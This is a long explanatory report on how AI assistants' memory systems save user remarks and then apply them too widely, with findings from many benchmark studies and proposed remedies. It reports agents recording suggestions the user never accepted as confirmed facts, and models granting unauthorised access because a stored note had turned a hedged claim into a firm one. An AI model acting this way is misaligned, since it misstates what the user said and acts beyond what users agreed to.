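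Discussing a patient's wishes beforehand doesn't reliably help relatives predict them. The 2006 review found no significant gain in accuracy from such discussions, though some smaller studies did, including a 1994 study of 50 pairs. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites research in which the discussions seemed only to make relatives less likely to say "I don't know". The relatives may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. An assistant that finds the portfolio remark in its notes could likewise stop treating its interpretation as a guess.

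Relatives' own attitudes may also affect their answers. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people wanted to follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. It suggested that some errors come from differences in how much risk each partner would accept.

### Predicting wishes with software

If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, an algorithm called a patient preference predictor might do better. It estimates what treatment a patient would want, typically from the choices of similar people. The stroke results show why this could work, but the estimate doesn't establish what the particular patient, rather than an average person, would have chosen, which is what the New Jersey court wanted to know in *Matter of Conroy*.

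In 2024, the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version to fill this gap. They would further train a language model on the patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records and similar material, then use it to predict what the patient would choose. Some of that material would be remarks like O'Connor's. If the model took a common complaint about being a burden as a sign of this patient's particular wishes, it would repeat the mistake the New York majority feared and present the result as a precise-looking probability.

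Researchers would also struggle to check the predictions, because they can't find out what unconscious patients want. They have to compare the predictions with what people said about imagined situations while well. Even a correct prediction that someone would refuse treatment isn't a refusal, which matters if the point is to respect the person's own decision.

In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 people who had made these decisions for others supported using a predictor. The other five said they had decided according to the patient's best interests, so a prediction of the patient's wishes wouldn't have helped them. Participants wanted to keep control of the decision, and they worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care or that the software might be biased against minority groups.

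### Where the comparison fails

The judges had to interpret O'Connor's remarks because nobody could ask her about the tube, and they had to choose between feeding her and letting her die. An assistant can usually ask the user, and it can correct most of its mistakes later.

The legal cases are more relevant when asking wouldn't work. Asking about a large loss can reveal it, and a user on a long flight may not reply before the Friday deadline. The assistant then has to rely on what the user said earlier, as the judges did, and should give more weight to the likely harm from each mistake than to how sweeping the user's words were.

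An assistant also has better evidence of what the person said, because software can store a remark word for word. The New York judges depended on witnesses' memories of conversations up to 21 years old. But a written record can still be wrong. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which the orders in patients' medical records matched the patients' expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time.

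## What happens to a remark when an assistant saves it?

Most memory systems would save the portfolio remark as a short note rather than word for word. They select what seems worth keeping from a conversation, rewrite it, file the note with others, and later retrieve the notes that seem relevant to a new request. The limits of what the user said can disappear at any of these steps. If selection, rewriting and retrieval each independently preserved those limits 80% of the time, about half of remarks (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) would reach a later answer with their limits intact.

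A system might write any of these notes after the portfolio remark:

| Possible note | What the rewrite changed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| "In March, while budgeting, the user said they didn't want to know how their portfolio was doing" | Almost nothing | The assistant can still judge each case |
| "User prefers not to hear about their investments" | Wider topic, no date or occasion | The assistant holds back the form |
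| "Never discuss the portfolio" | A request became a rule | The assistant won't answer the house question |
| "User avoids financial news" | A request became a trait | The assistant leaves out a rise in mortgage rates |

The last three are examples of status promotion: the remark has become a lasting preference, a rule or a trait.

A note can also leave out the assistant's uncertainty. In the earlier calculation, the assistant was 73% sure that the user minded only the daily rises and falls. If it saves "User doesn't want daily price updates", it starts the next conversation with no record that this was a guess.

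### What gets saved

Users rarely decide what an assistant saves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 notes from the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories. Only 4% of the notes followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "store", so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% without being asked. The keyword search would have missed requests worded differently, but probably too few to change the result much. About half of the notes contained psychological information, such as what the person wanted, believed or feared. Most notes (84%) stayed close to what the user had said.

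Models also miss much of what is worth saving. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on picking out what to keep from generated conversations, and compared their choices with lists that people had checked. On average, open-weight models found 15% of the listed items and proprietary models found 18%. Both groups answered about 91% of later questions correctly when given the right memories. When they had to build and search the memory themselves, open-weight models answered 48% correctly and proprietary models 57%. Many of the missed items can't have been essential, since the models still answered about half the questions, but a user can't count on an assistant to keep any particular remark.

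### Losing the hedge, the speaker and the date

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how two products, mem0 and LangMem, store a tentative remark. Both use a language model to turn conversations into separate facts. The remark casually mentioned that a colleague named Alice had been promoted to administrator. Kwon tried five wordings, and both products turned every one into a firm statement that Alice was an administrator. A simpler system that stored each message verbatim kept the tentative wording.

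The wording of the saved memory affected what models did next. Kwon had five models decide whether to grant access requests from Alice, who had only a viewer's rights. When the memory stated flatly that she was an administrator, the models granted every request an administrator could make. Attributing the claim to a user made a clear difference for only one model. "Alice is probably an admin" stopped both Claude models from granting anything and cut the other three models' grants by at least half, but four of the five treated "reportedly" like a flat statement. A newer model, GPT-5.4, discounted hearsay almost completely, but even a careful model can't recover a hedge that the memory system has deleted.

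These tests are small and artificial, they involve facts rather than preferences, and they don't show how often the problem occurs in real use. But they show that the wording of a note can matter more than its source. Saving the portfolio remark as "User said they don't want to know" may therefore protect the user little better than saving it as "User doesn't want to know".

The date of a remark can matter as much as its hedge. Kwon also tested remarks that were true when the user made them but later stopped being true. If the user corrected the remark in the same conversation, both products updated their notes. If the change happened outside that conversation, they kept the old claim as a current fact in all four test conversations. Preferences can go out of date in the same way, but an assistant reading an undated note has no reason to suspect that one has.

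*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a program that compares a note with its source and flags missing denials, conditions, hedges, speakers and dates. These omissions accounted for 55% of the bad notes from conversations containing hearsay, but only 7% of those from business email, where most bad notes added something that wasn't in the source. On 44 real notes, the program caught 95% of the bad ones, and about one flag in four was a false alarm.

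The program relies mainly on word lists, which work better for some qualifiers than others. In separate tests on text labelled by other researchers, it recognised 94% of denials but only 67% of conditions, 66% of hedges and 49% of mentions of who had said something. Users state the scope of a preference most directly with a condition, as in "don't tell me unless it's urgent", so a check that misses a third of conditions would let many overgeneralized notes through.

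### How often notes become firmer than the remark

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured status promotion using 1,600 tasks built from 100 claims. They presented each claim in four styles, from a passing opinion to a procedure for future work, and spread it through the conversation in four ways. Sixteen models attempted the tasks in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which let a model use tools and keep its own notes. In each run, a scripted user made the claim over a five-message chat. The researchers then erased the conversation but kept the notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new session, so anything the agent remembered had to come from its notes.

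In one task, the user said that decluttering erases personal history and that the right approach was to catalogue and keep everything, which they called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as the user's preference. In the next session, the user asked for a decluttering guide for new clients and didn't mention the method, but the agent still told the clients to catalogue every item.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the user's claim as a stable preference, a fact or a reusable procedure, which the study counts as giving the claim more authority than the user did. In 25.0% of runs, the note left out that the claim came from the user or that it was uncertain. The 38.8% figure may be somewhat too high because the study classifies notes by their content. It counts a note that records a procedure even if the user had offered the claim as a procedure for future tasks.

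Another model judged whether the later answers relied on the claim, using four measures such as siding with it or treating it as fact. Averaged over these measures, the answers relied on the claim 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. The second figure is well above zero because a question can lead a model to the same view without any note. The researchers didn't choose at random which runs would save the claim, so some of the difference could reflect the kinds of claims and models involved. But among runs of the same task, the rate was still 28.4 percentage points higher when the agent had saved the claim, and it was higher in all 32 combinations of model and framework.

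These figures measure more than how far agents extend a preference. Many of the claims are dubious opinions, and half come from an online advice forum. For those, the benchmark treats the top comment as the right answer. The agent that wrote the decluttering guide both applied one person's taste to other people and gave poor advice. The portfolio remark can't be false in this way, so the 68.1% doesn't predict how often an assistant would apply it too widely.

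The tasks whose follow-up questions moved to a different subject come closer to testing scope. In those tasks, answers relied on the claim in 43.4% of runs when the agent had saved it and 17.8% when it hadn't. This result comes from only 18 of the 100 claims, but it suggests that a note about one subject often affects answers about another.

A remark's phrasing strongly affects whether an agent saves it. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims phrased as personal opinions and 57% of the same claims phrased as procedures. OpenClaw saved 7% and 77%. The portfolio remark falls between the two types, since it is an aside phrased as an instruction. A user who says "ugh, I'd rather not know" may have to repeat it in every conversation, while one who says "don't tell me" may create a lasting rule without meaning to.

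Newer models did better. The latest models from four developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, saved the claim in 10% to 30% of runs, depending on the model and framework. They relied on it in 40.8% of runs when they had saved it and 16.8% when they hadn't, compared with 75.9% and 47.3% for their predecessors. Mao and colleagues emphasise that a saved note now multiplies the rate by 2.4 rather than 1.6, but the gap in percentage points narrowed slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0. The newer models are much less easily swayed overall, but a saved note still has nearly as much effect.

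### Suggestions the user never accepted

A note can also attribute the assistant's own idea to the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking. In one version the user agrees, and in another they move on without responding. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user agreed and ask if they never responded.

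None of the memory systems tested got both cases right more than 23% of the time. When models were given the complete history instead, none exceeded 14%. Tests of two full personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, revealed part of the cause. The agents recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals they kept in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user, depending on the agent and model.

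This creates a risk for an assistant that states its assumptions. If the user doesn't respond to the assumption suggested earlier for the portfolio remark, the memory system may save it as "User wants forms and fraud alerts but no gains or losses". The guess may be good, but the assistant can no longer tell that the user never said it and may later treat the list as complete.

In a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users implicitly accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals and didn't take up another 24.3%. Agents responded to these two cases in much the same way. A note that recorded "assistant proposed this, user didn't respond" would at least leave open whether the user accepted the proposal.

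### Updating and finding the note

Later remarks can make an earlier note misleading. If the user says in June, "OK, go on, tell me today", a system that overwrites old notes might replace the portfolio remark with "User wants portfolio updates". Lu and colleagues point out that overwriting erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one the user has withdrawn. A system that keeps both notes avoids this loss but has to retrieve them together.

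Retrieval often misses relevant notes. *EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on questions whose answers depend on linked notes, such as a preference and a later exception to it. Three of the five systems failed to retrieve everything relevant in 58% to 62% of cases. An assistant could therefore find the user's original remark but miss a later exception, such as "but do tell me about fraud". Even when the systems had found all the relevant notes, models answered only about half the questions correctly, and telling them to reconsider the notes before answering made them slightly worse. An assistant may also fail to use a simple, correct note. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an assistant saves a peanut allergy and then ignores it when recommending a Thai dish.

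### Correcting a note or preventing it

Mao and colleagues tried four remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table gives the percentage of runs in which later answers relied on the claim, before and after each remedy. The last row includes all follow-up questions, while the other rows include only questions on the original subject.

| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 36.3 → 33.6 | 37.9 → 35.1 |
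| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 36.3 → 30.3 | 37.9 → 31.6 |
| The agent receives an instruction to treat every note as unverified | 36.3 → 27.8 | 37.9 → 29.4 |
| The agent receives a strong instruction not to save the claim | 35.3 → 29.3 | 36.5 → 29.9 |

Without a saved note, the rates were 30.0% and 32.6%, so the strong instruction removed essentially all of the extra reliance. A weaker warning removed much less of it. Asking the agent to fix the note worked better than taking the claim back in conversation, but about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes afterwards. A user who asks an assistant to forget something has reason to check that it did.

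Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest rates, but the study didn't measure how many useful preferences the agent stopped following as a result. Kwon's access tests suggest that the number could be high. Under a strong instruction to distrust the memory, models referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. The effects of a milder "unverified" tag varied unpredictably between models. If the assistant distrusted all its notes, the user who made the portfolio remark might hear about every fall in value, because the assistant would no longer rely on its record that they asked not to.

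A narrower remedy is to tell the memory system to preserve the user's degree of certainty. When Kwon did this, models wrongly granted 10% of requests instead of 45%, and they still acted on statements the user had made firmly. This remedy also stores the remark rather than discarding it. A similar instruction could preserve the user's topic words, so that "how my portfolio is doing" doesn't become "investments".

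### Notes that record their own limits

Several designs store a remark's limits in separate fields. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, proposes four: the claim, its source, how certain it is, and when it held. To test this, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the uncertainty either in labelled fields or in a bracketed aside, and had models shorten them along with other notes to fit a very tight word limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the uncertainty 56% of the time with labelled fields and 41% with the aside. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it 30% of the time with labelled fields and 14% with the aside, and making the aside longer didn't help either model.

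Even a label that survives may not help, since the models in the access tests often ignored an "unverified" tag next to a confident sentence. It is probably best for the assistant to word the sentence tentatively and also label the date and source so that they survive later shortening.

Fields can also help an assistant act within what the user agreed to. Chen and colleagues added a record of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applied. They also added a check before any consequential action. With LangMem as the memory system, these additions raised the share of paired cases that a Qwen model got right from 21% to 51%, and reduced its unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%. Removing the check made the agents' actions less accurate, so the record alone doesn't explain the improvement.

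Xiang and colleagues' system links notes that update or contradict one another and retrieves them together. With a small Qwen model, it averaged 59.9 out of 100 across four benchmarks, compared with 53.6 for the next best system.

HabitusMem, the system by Lu and colleagues, also uses separate fields, but it keeps the original conversations and writes new notes for each request. On a test of personalised answers, two large models using these notes chose the right answer 53.7% and 48.4% of the time, nearly five percentage points more than with the best competing memory system. Giving the models the full history raised their scores by another three or four points, but they had to read about 60 times as much text.

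The separate fields accounted for little of this, since a version trained to write plain sentences was only 1.3 and 1.9 points less accurate. Accuracy fell by 13 to 15 points when the system wrote its notes without seeing the user's request. This suggests that a remark's scope is easier to judge once a particular case has come up, though some of the drop may have occurred because the system was trained to expect a request.

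Lu and colleagues' smaller tests show that recording a preference's limits in fields can help an assistant observe them but doesn't guarantee that it will. In one set, a preference applied only when the user was with their partner, and the question was about the user alone. A Qwen model answered correctly in all ten cases with the fields and in seven with plain sentences, but a DeepSeek model with the same fields managed only two. In another set, the user had withdrawn a preference. The notes recorded the withdrawal correctly all ten times, but one model acted on it only once and the other only twice.

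### The case for storing less

If an assistant never saves a remark, the remark can't become a rule that the user has to find and correct. Irrelevant history can also make answers worse, though this depends on the model. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the Qwen model answered 64% of the general-knowledge questions correctly without any memory, compared with 52% when it had the user's full history. The DeepSeek model did much better with the history than without it.

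Storing less also protects privacy. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved notes of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such details unless the user asked. A note that someone can't bear to look at their investments is sensitive too, especially if they share the account with a spouse.

Forgetting the portfolio remark is worse for the user than forgetting a favourite restaurant. The user can name the restaurant again, but they find out the remark was forgotten by hearing the news they had asked not to hear. Saving nothing works better for a remark that was probably about one moment, such as a complaint after an alarming headline, than for one the user has repeated over several weeks.

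An assistant can save the remark with very little interpretation. It could record the user's exact words, the date, that they were working on a budget, and that they gave no reason or end date. Keeping the exact words doesn't guarantee a good reading, since most of the models in Kwon's tests overlooked a casual hedge even in a verbatim record. But it lets a better model, or the user, reread the remark later. The drawbacks are a longer note and more work each time the assistant needs it. HabitusMem took about 17 seconds on one processor to write its notes for each request.

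## Why do models apply a preference where it does not belong?

A model that has accurately noted the portfolio remark can still give a bad answer, because it also has to judge whether the note matters for the current request. Models often judge this well when it is their only task, but when they also have to write a reply, they tend to use whatever preferences they have been given. Researchers call this over-personalization, which means using remembered facts or preferences about a user where they don't belong.

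### Four ways to misapply a preference

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 scenarios that test whether AI models can recognise this mistake. Each is a conversation of about 27 turns that ends with a request. One reply handles the user's preferences well, and another contains a single deliberate error. Four of the nine kinds of error give a preference too much influence. The last column of the table shows how an assistant could make the same errors with the portfolio remark.

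| Error | Example in the test | With the portfolio remark |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant use | The user won't go to see tribute acts, so the assistant recommends the "original" branch of a restaurant | The user asks for a film, and the assistant leaves out one about Wall Street |
| Unsupported inference | The user once skipped an expensive trip, so the assistant plans a cheap birthday party, although the user has said budget is no concern | The assistant concludes that the user is short of money and suggests cheaper holidays |
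| Scope leakage | The user gives no refunds on their own holiday rental, and the assistant brings this up when they ask about a restaurant's cancellation policy | The user manages their mother's account, and the assistant won't say how hers is doing |
| Soft wish treated as the main criterion | The user prefers female practitioners "if possible", and the assistant puts this first in an urgent search for a dermatologist | The assistant won't discuss savings at all in the household budget |

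All of these replies start from something the user really said or did, so checking them for false statements wouldn't reveal the problem.

Developers often use AI models to grade assistants' replies, but Liu and colleagues found that these graders miss many errors in how assistants apply preferences. For all four models with published scores, the hardest of the nine errors to catch was treating a mild wish as the main criterion, which they flagged between 11% and 43% of the time. They were better at recognizing that a preference belonged to somebody else or had expired than at judging how strongly it should count. A developer who relied on such a grader could unknowingly release an assistant that turns mild wishes into strict rules.

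### The opposite failure

Until recently, researchers worried more about assistants forgetting preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a test that pairs 1,000 preferences with requests where an ordinary answer would violate the preference. In one example, a user who has said "I don't like jazz" asks what to do on a trip to New Orleans, where many popular attractions involve jazz. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most of the models tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

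The strongest models of that period did better on a subset about restaurants. After ten turns, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the preference 50% of the time and its reasoning model o3 followed it 71% of the time. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised these figures to 98% and 100%, so the models could find the preference but often didn't use it without a reminder. After 300 turns, the figures were 11% and 5% without the reminder, and 70% and 43% with it.

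Newer tests that list the preferences next to the request show the opposite problem. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a test in which some preferences suit the request and others don't. Models rarely ignored a relevant preference, but they often used irrelevant ones.

These findings are compatible because PrefEval buries the preference in a long conversation, while a memory system retrieves it as a note and puts it beside the request. So an assistant could fail to apply the portfolio remark later in the same long March chat, then apply it too widely in October, when memory supplies it as a note.

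PrefEval also includes only requests to which the preference applies, so a model could score well by applying every preference to every request. Zhao and colleagues found that training on their examples made models follow preferences better, but such training doesn't teach a model to ignore a preference when it doesn't apply.

### Knowing, deciding and writing

A model might not recognize that a preference is out of place. It might recognize this but decide to use the preference anyway. Or it might decide to leave the preference out, then use it while writing the reply. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) measured these three steps separately in four open-weight models.

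They used RPEval and BenchPreS, a 2026 benchmark by Yoon, Kim and colleagues that tests whether models avoid applying user preferences that don't suit the recipient or task. About two thirds of the preferences in BenchPreS are out of place.

When Google's Gemma-4-31B only had to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress", it correctly labelled 99% of the out-of-place preferences in BenchPreS. When it had to write replies, another model scored how much the same preferences leaked into them at an average of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. The other three models labelled 79% to 91% of these preferences correctly and had average leakage scores of 9.04 to 9.51.

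Some of this gap may come from the instructions. The labelling prompt explained that a preference could be inappropriate, while the writing prompt told the model to use the stored preferences to write a suitable reply. The later experiments compare more closely matched prompts.

Jang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activity. The probes could largely identify which preferences belonged, even when the model was about to write a reply. In one model's middle and later layers, they scored between 0.8 and 1, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on activity from when the model was labelling preferences also worked when it was about to write.

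The information is therefore still present, but the model may not use it. The model often applied a preference even when a probe classified that preference with high confidence as out of place.

To separate bad decisions from bad writing, the next experiment had the models label each preference and then write a reply in the same response. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test set, the models more often followed a wrong label than strayed from a right one. The labels also got worse when the models had to write a reply. Ministral-3-8B, a small model from Mistral, correctly labelled 84% of the out-of-place preferences in BenchPreS when labelling was its only task, but 19% when it also had to reply.

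More reasoning didn't solve the problem. On BenchPreS, leakage from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was 8.04 with a low reasoning setting and 8.06 with a high one.

### The shift towards applying

A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast might be unable to tell toast from a fire, or it might be set to go off too easily. Changing the setting can fix only the second fault. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two faults in people's judgments, and Jang and colleagues applied it to models.

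A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so researchers can see how close it came to choosing the other label. The decision score compares the two:

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

A positive score s means the model is more likely to apply the preference than to leave it out, and a negative score means the opposite. If these are the only two labels, the probability of "Apply" is 1/(1 + e^−s).

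The researchers used three versions of the prompt to ask the model for labels only, labels followed by the fixed phrase "Task completed.", or labels followed by a personalised reply. They measured the score before the model had written any reply, so any difference had to come from the instruction alone.

Asking for the fixed phrase changed the average score very little in three of the models and lowered it in Gemma. Asking for a reply raised the average in all 12 combinations of model and test set, by between 0.30 and 5.17. For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, the rise was 3.03, which would move a preference from a score of −2 to 1.03 and increase the model's chance of applying it from 12% to 74%.

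The models' ability to tell the two kinds of preference apart changed much less. The study measured this as the chance that a preference that belongs scores higher than one that doesn't. In 11 of the 12 combinations, any drop was within the margin the researchers had set in advance for noise.

They conclude that the models are biased towards applying preferences and haven't lost the ability to judge them. The evidence for the bias is strong, but the bias may not be the whole explanation. The ability to judge fell slightly in nine of the 12 combinations, and the noise margins were as wide as 0.12. In the earlier test on BenchPreS, Gemma also applied fewer of the preferences that did belong once it had to reply (64% instead of 88%), whereas a bias towards applying preferences would have raised that share.

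The study doesn't establish where the bias comes from. Training may have rewarded replies that visibly use what the user has said, but that is a guess.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to requests for silence. Applying most preferences means changing or adding something in the reply, but applying the portfolio remark means leaving something out, and the study doesn't report results for that kind of preference separately. If the bias extends to such requests, an assistant might correctly say that the remark doesn't cover fraud and still omit the fraud alert from the weekly summary.

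### Correcting the decision

If a model's scores are all too high by about the same amount, subtracting that amount should help. Jang and colleagues estimated the average rise, λ, on a fifth of the examples and subtracted it from every score in the rest:

corrected s = s − λ

In the example above, subtracting 3.03 would lower the chance of applying the preference from 74% back to 12%. This correction requires no retraining. On BenchPreS, it raised the share of out-of-place preferences that Ministral-3-8B labelled correctly from 15% to 71%, and Gemma's from 86% to 95%.

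The replies didn't always improve as much as the labels. On the part of RPEval with explicitly stated preferences, Ministral-3-8B's leakage fell only from 5.37 to 4.94, and Gemma's didn't change. Subtracting the same number from every score also makes a model drop some preferences it should have kept. In Gemma, asking for a reply raised the score by 0.30 on one test set and 5.17 on another, so a correction that suits one kind of task could be far too strong or too weak for another. To make this correction, developers also need labelled examples and access to the model's probabilities.

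Separating the two tasks avoids these requirements. The model labels the preferences in one call, then receives its labels in a second call and writes the reply. On BenchPreS, this reduced leakage from 9.0–9.5 to 1.1–3.3, and the replies followed the suitable preferences at least as well as before. The gains were much smaller when earlier conversations only implied the preferences, with leakage staying between 4.9 and 6.2.

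An assistant could likewise judge whether the portfolio remark covers a fraud alert before writing a message. This takes an extra call and helps only when the separate judgment is right, but nothing else in the study reduced leakage as much.

### Retrieval and attention

Memory systems make the problem worse by supplying notes unrelated to the request. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tested assistants with and without memory on 1,700 questions, checking for irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement with the user and repetitive answers. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and memory system. Part of this drop was inevitable, because an assistant without memories can't bring them up at the wrong moment.

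Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved notes even for completely unrelated questions, although they could have returned none. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. High weights don't prove that the notes caused the bad answers, but they are consistent with the models' tendency to use whatever they receive.

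Better retrieval alone can't solve this, because a note can resemble the question and still not belong in the answer. Filtering or condensing the notes improved the scores by up to 20%, but the most helpful methods often made assistants worse at recalling information they needed.

The content of the notes also matters. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a user profile, retrieved conversations, both or neither. Personal information worsened the models' scores for irrelevant personalization by an average of 45.9%, and the profile generally reduced their accuracy on reasoning questions more than the retrieved conversations did. A summary such as "User avoids financial news" may therefore be riskier than a record of the conversation in which the user made the portfolio remark.

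Sorting notes by subject helps a little. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in Language Models via Structured Memory*, by Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, reports that reorganising the same memories into subject areas chosen to suit the contents reduced leakage between subjects by about 8% on average across seven models. This could keep the portfolio remark out of a conversation about films, but it wouldn't help with the fraud alert, which also belongs under finances.

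Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonaMem-v3* that adding a memory system increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others.

### Working out what the user meant

RPEval gives each preference one of three roles: the model should ignore it, let it support the answer, or let it dominate the answer. One user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, and a model that lets the preference dominate recommends fast tracks.

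People correctly identified 86% of the preferences that a model should ignore, while the four models identified 6% to 38%. When a request came with several preferences, people got all of them right 73% of the time and GPT-5 did so 2% of the time. Newer models that Jang and colleagues tested recognised 74% to 81% of the irrelevant preferences in an English translation of RPEval. But those models had only two labels to choose from, so not all of the difference is due to improvement in the models.

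Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5 ignored only 12% of them and the older DeepSeek-V3 ignored 38%, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all at 6%.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, builds on the pragmatic reasoning that Grice described and that Goodman and Frank expressed in mathematical form. It treats the use of a memory as a question about what the user meant by the new request:

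P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Each possible intent corresponds to a different way of using the preference. The first term on the right is the chance that a user with that intent would have phrased the request this way. A language model can't estimate this directly, so RP-Reasoner has it generate the request such a user would have written for each intent, then rank the intents by how closely these match the real request. The model also ranks the intents by how plausible they are for this user, without considering the request. RP-Reasoner adds the two ranks and picks the intent with the lowest total, breaking ties at random.

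Suppose the user who made the portfolio remark asks, "Can I afford a house?" If they wanted the remark to dominate the answer, they might have written "Just tell me yes or no, can I afford a house?" If they wanted the assistant to ignore it, they would probably have asked exactly what they did. An assistant might therefore rank the intents like this:

| Role of the remark | Rank from the wording | Rank from what the assistant knows | Total |
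|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Support | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dominate | 3 | 1 | 4 |

With these ranks, RP-Reasoner would choose at random. Ranks don't record how strong the evidence is, so even very telling wording couldn't break the tie. An assistant that noticed the tie could ask the user instead.

RP-Reasoner still improved the results considerably. It handled every preference correctly in 24% of cases in the part of RPEval with several preferences per request, compared with 7% for step-by-step reasoning, the best of the simpler methods in that comparison. The average severity of errors fell from about 3.5 to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In a separate test on failures collected from a large commercial assistant, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt.

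Telling the model to judge whether each memory was relevant reduced the figure for the commercial failures to 13%. In PrefEval, a reminder nearly eliminated short-range forgetting, so the same kind of instruction can reduce forgetting while making models more likely to apply a preference where it does not belong. Developers who add "consider the user's preferences" to a prompt should check for both errors.

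RP-Reasoner also depends on having a request to interpret. A fraud alert arrives without one, so the assistant has no new wording from the user to compare with anything.

### Training a model on the limits of a preference

In 2024, Stephan and colleagues were among the first to address overgeneralized feedback directly. Their method, C3PO, described earlier, changes the model itself by training it on examples of where a piece of feedback applies and where it doesn't.

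One piece of feedback asks for only a code snippet, with no explanation, in answer to specific Python coding questions. GPT-4 first writes in-scope requests, to which the feedback applies, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python." It also writes near-scope requests, which look related but to which the feedback shouldn't apply, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for processing language. Out-of-scope requests come from an existing collection and are unrelated to the feedback, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.

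The model answers all of these as it normally would. For the in-scope requests, it then revises its answers to follow the feedback. Training combines three goals in one quantity, called the loss, which it tries to make as small as possible:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

The direct preference optimization (DPO) term falls as the model comes to favour the revised answers over the originals. The two supervised fine-tuning (SFT) terms rise if the model becomes less likely to give its original answers to the other requests. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two terms count.

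Training on the in-scope examples alone, without the restraint, changed the model's behaviour on other requests by 0.52 on the study's scale, compared with 0.15 for the full method. It also made the model follow the feedback less well where the feedback did apply. But restraining the model too much, by forcing it to match its original word probabilities on the other requests, made it follow the feedback much less.

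Stephan and colleagues summarise the benefit as a 30% reduction in overgeneralization compared with putting the feedback in the prompt. The average scores given earlier suggest a larger reduction.

Much of the work from 2026 leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its notes, its prompt or its decision score. This suits passing remarks, because a user can delete a note more easily than undo training. The near-scope idea is still useful for testing. *OP-Bench* includes "baiting" questions that seem related to a user's interests but aren't about them, and PairPref uses paired cases for a similar purpose.

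C3PO can teach a boundary precisely, but it relies on GPT-4 to decide where the boundary is. For the portfolio remark, the form and the fraud alert would make good near-scope examples if GPT-4 judged that the remark didn't cover them. If GPT-4 judged that the remark did cover them, C3PO would train the model to stay silent about both.

### Who decides the correct scope?

In most of these tests, the people who state the preferences are fictional, so a model or a researcher decides what they meant.

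| Test or method | Who sets the correct scope | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| PrefEval | The researchers, who chose requests to which each preference applies | Manual selection of the pairs |
| C3PO | GPT-4, which writes the in-scope and near-scope requests | People wrote half of the feedback |
| RPEval | GPT-4.1, which writes preferences to fit a chosen role | In-house language researchers |
| PersEvalBench | A Claude model, before it writes the conversation | Graduate students, on 100 scenarios |

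Setting the answer in advance makes a test easier to control, but it also means the conversation is written to support one answer, whereas the portfolio remark was not. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that there is no perfectly objective standard for when an assistant should use a preference.

To gauge how well the benchmark's labels match ordinary judgment, Liu and colleagues had two people decide whether each remembered fact or preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. The two initially agreed 70% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements, 86.3% of their answers matched the benchmark's.

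The same two people also judged the finished replies. They caught 94.4% of the errors in which a reply neglected a preference, but on average only 56.3% of those in which a reply used a preference that didn't belong. They may have overlooked the misplaced preferences, which are often subtle, or found some of those replies acceptable. If you ask about a restaurant's refund policy, a reminder of your own is odd, but not everyone would call it a mistake.

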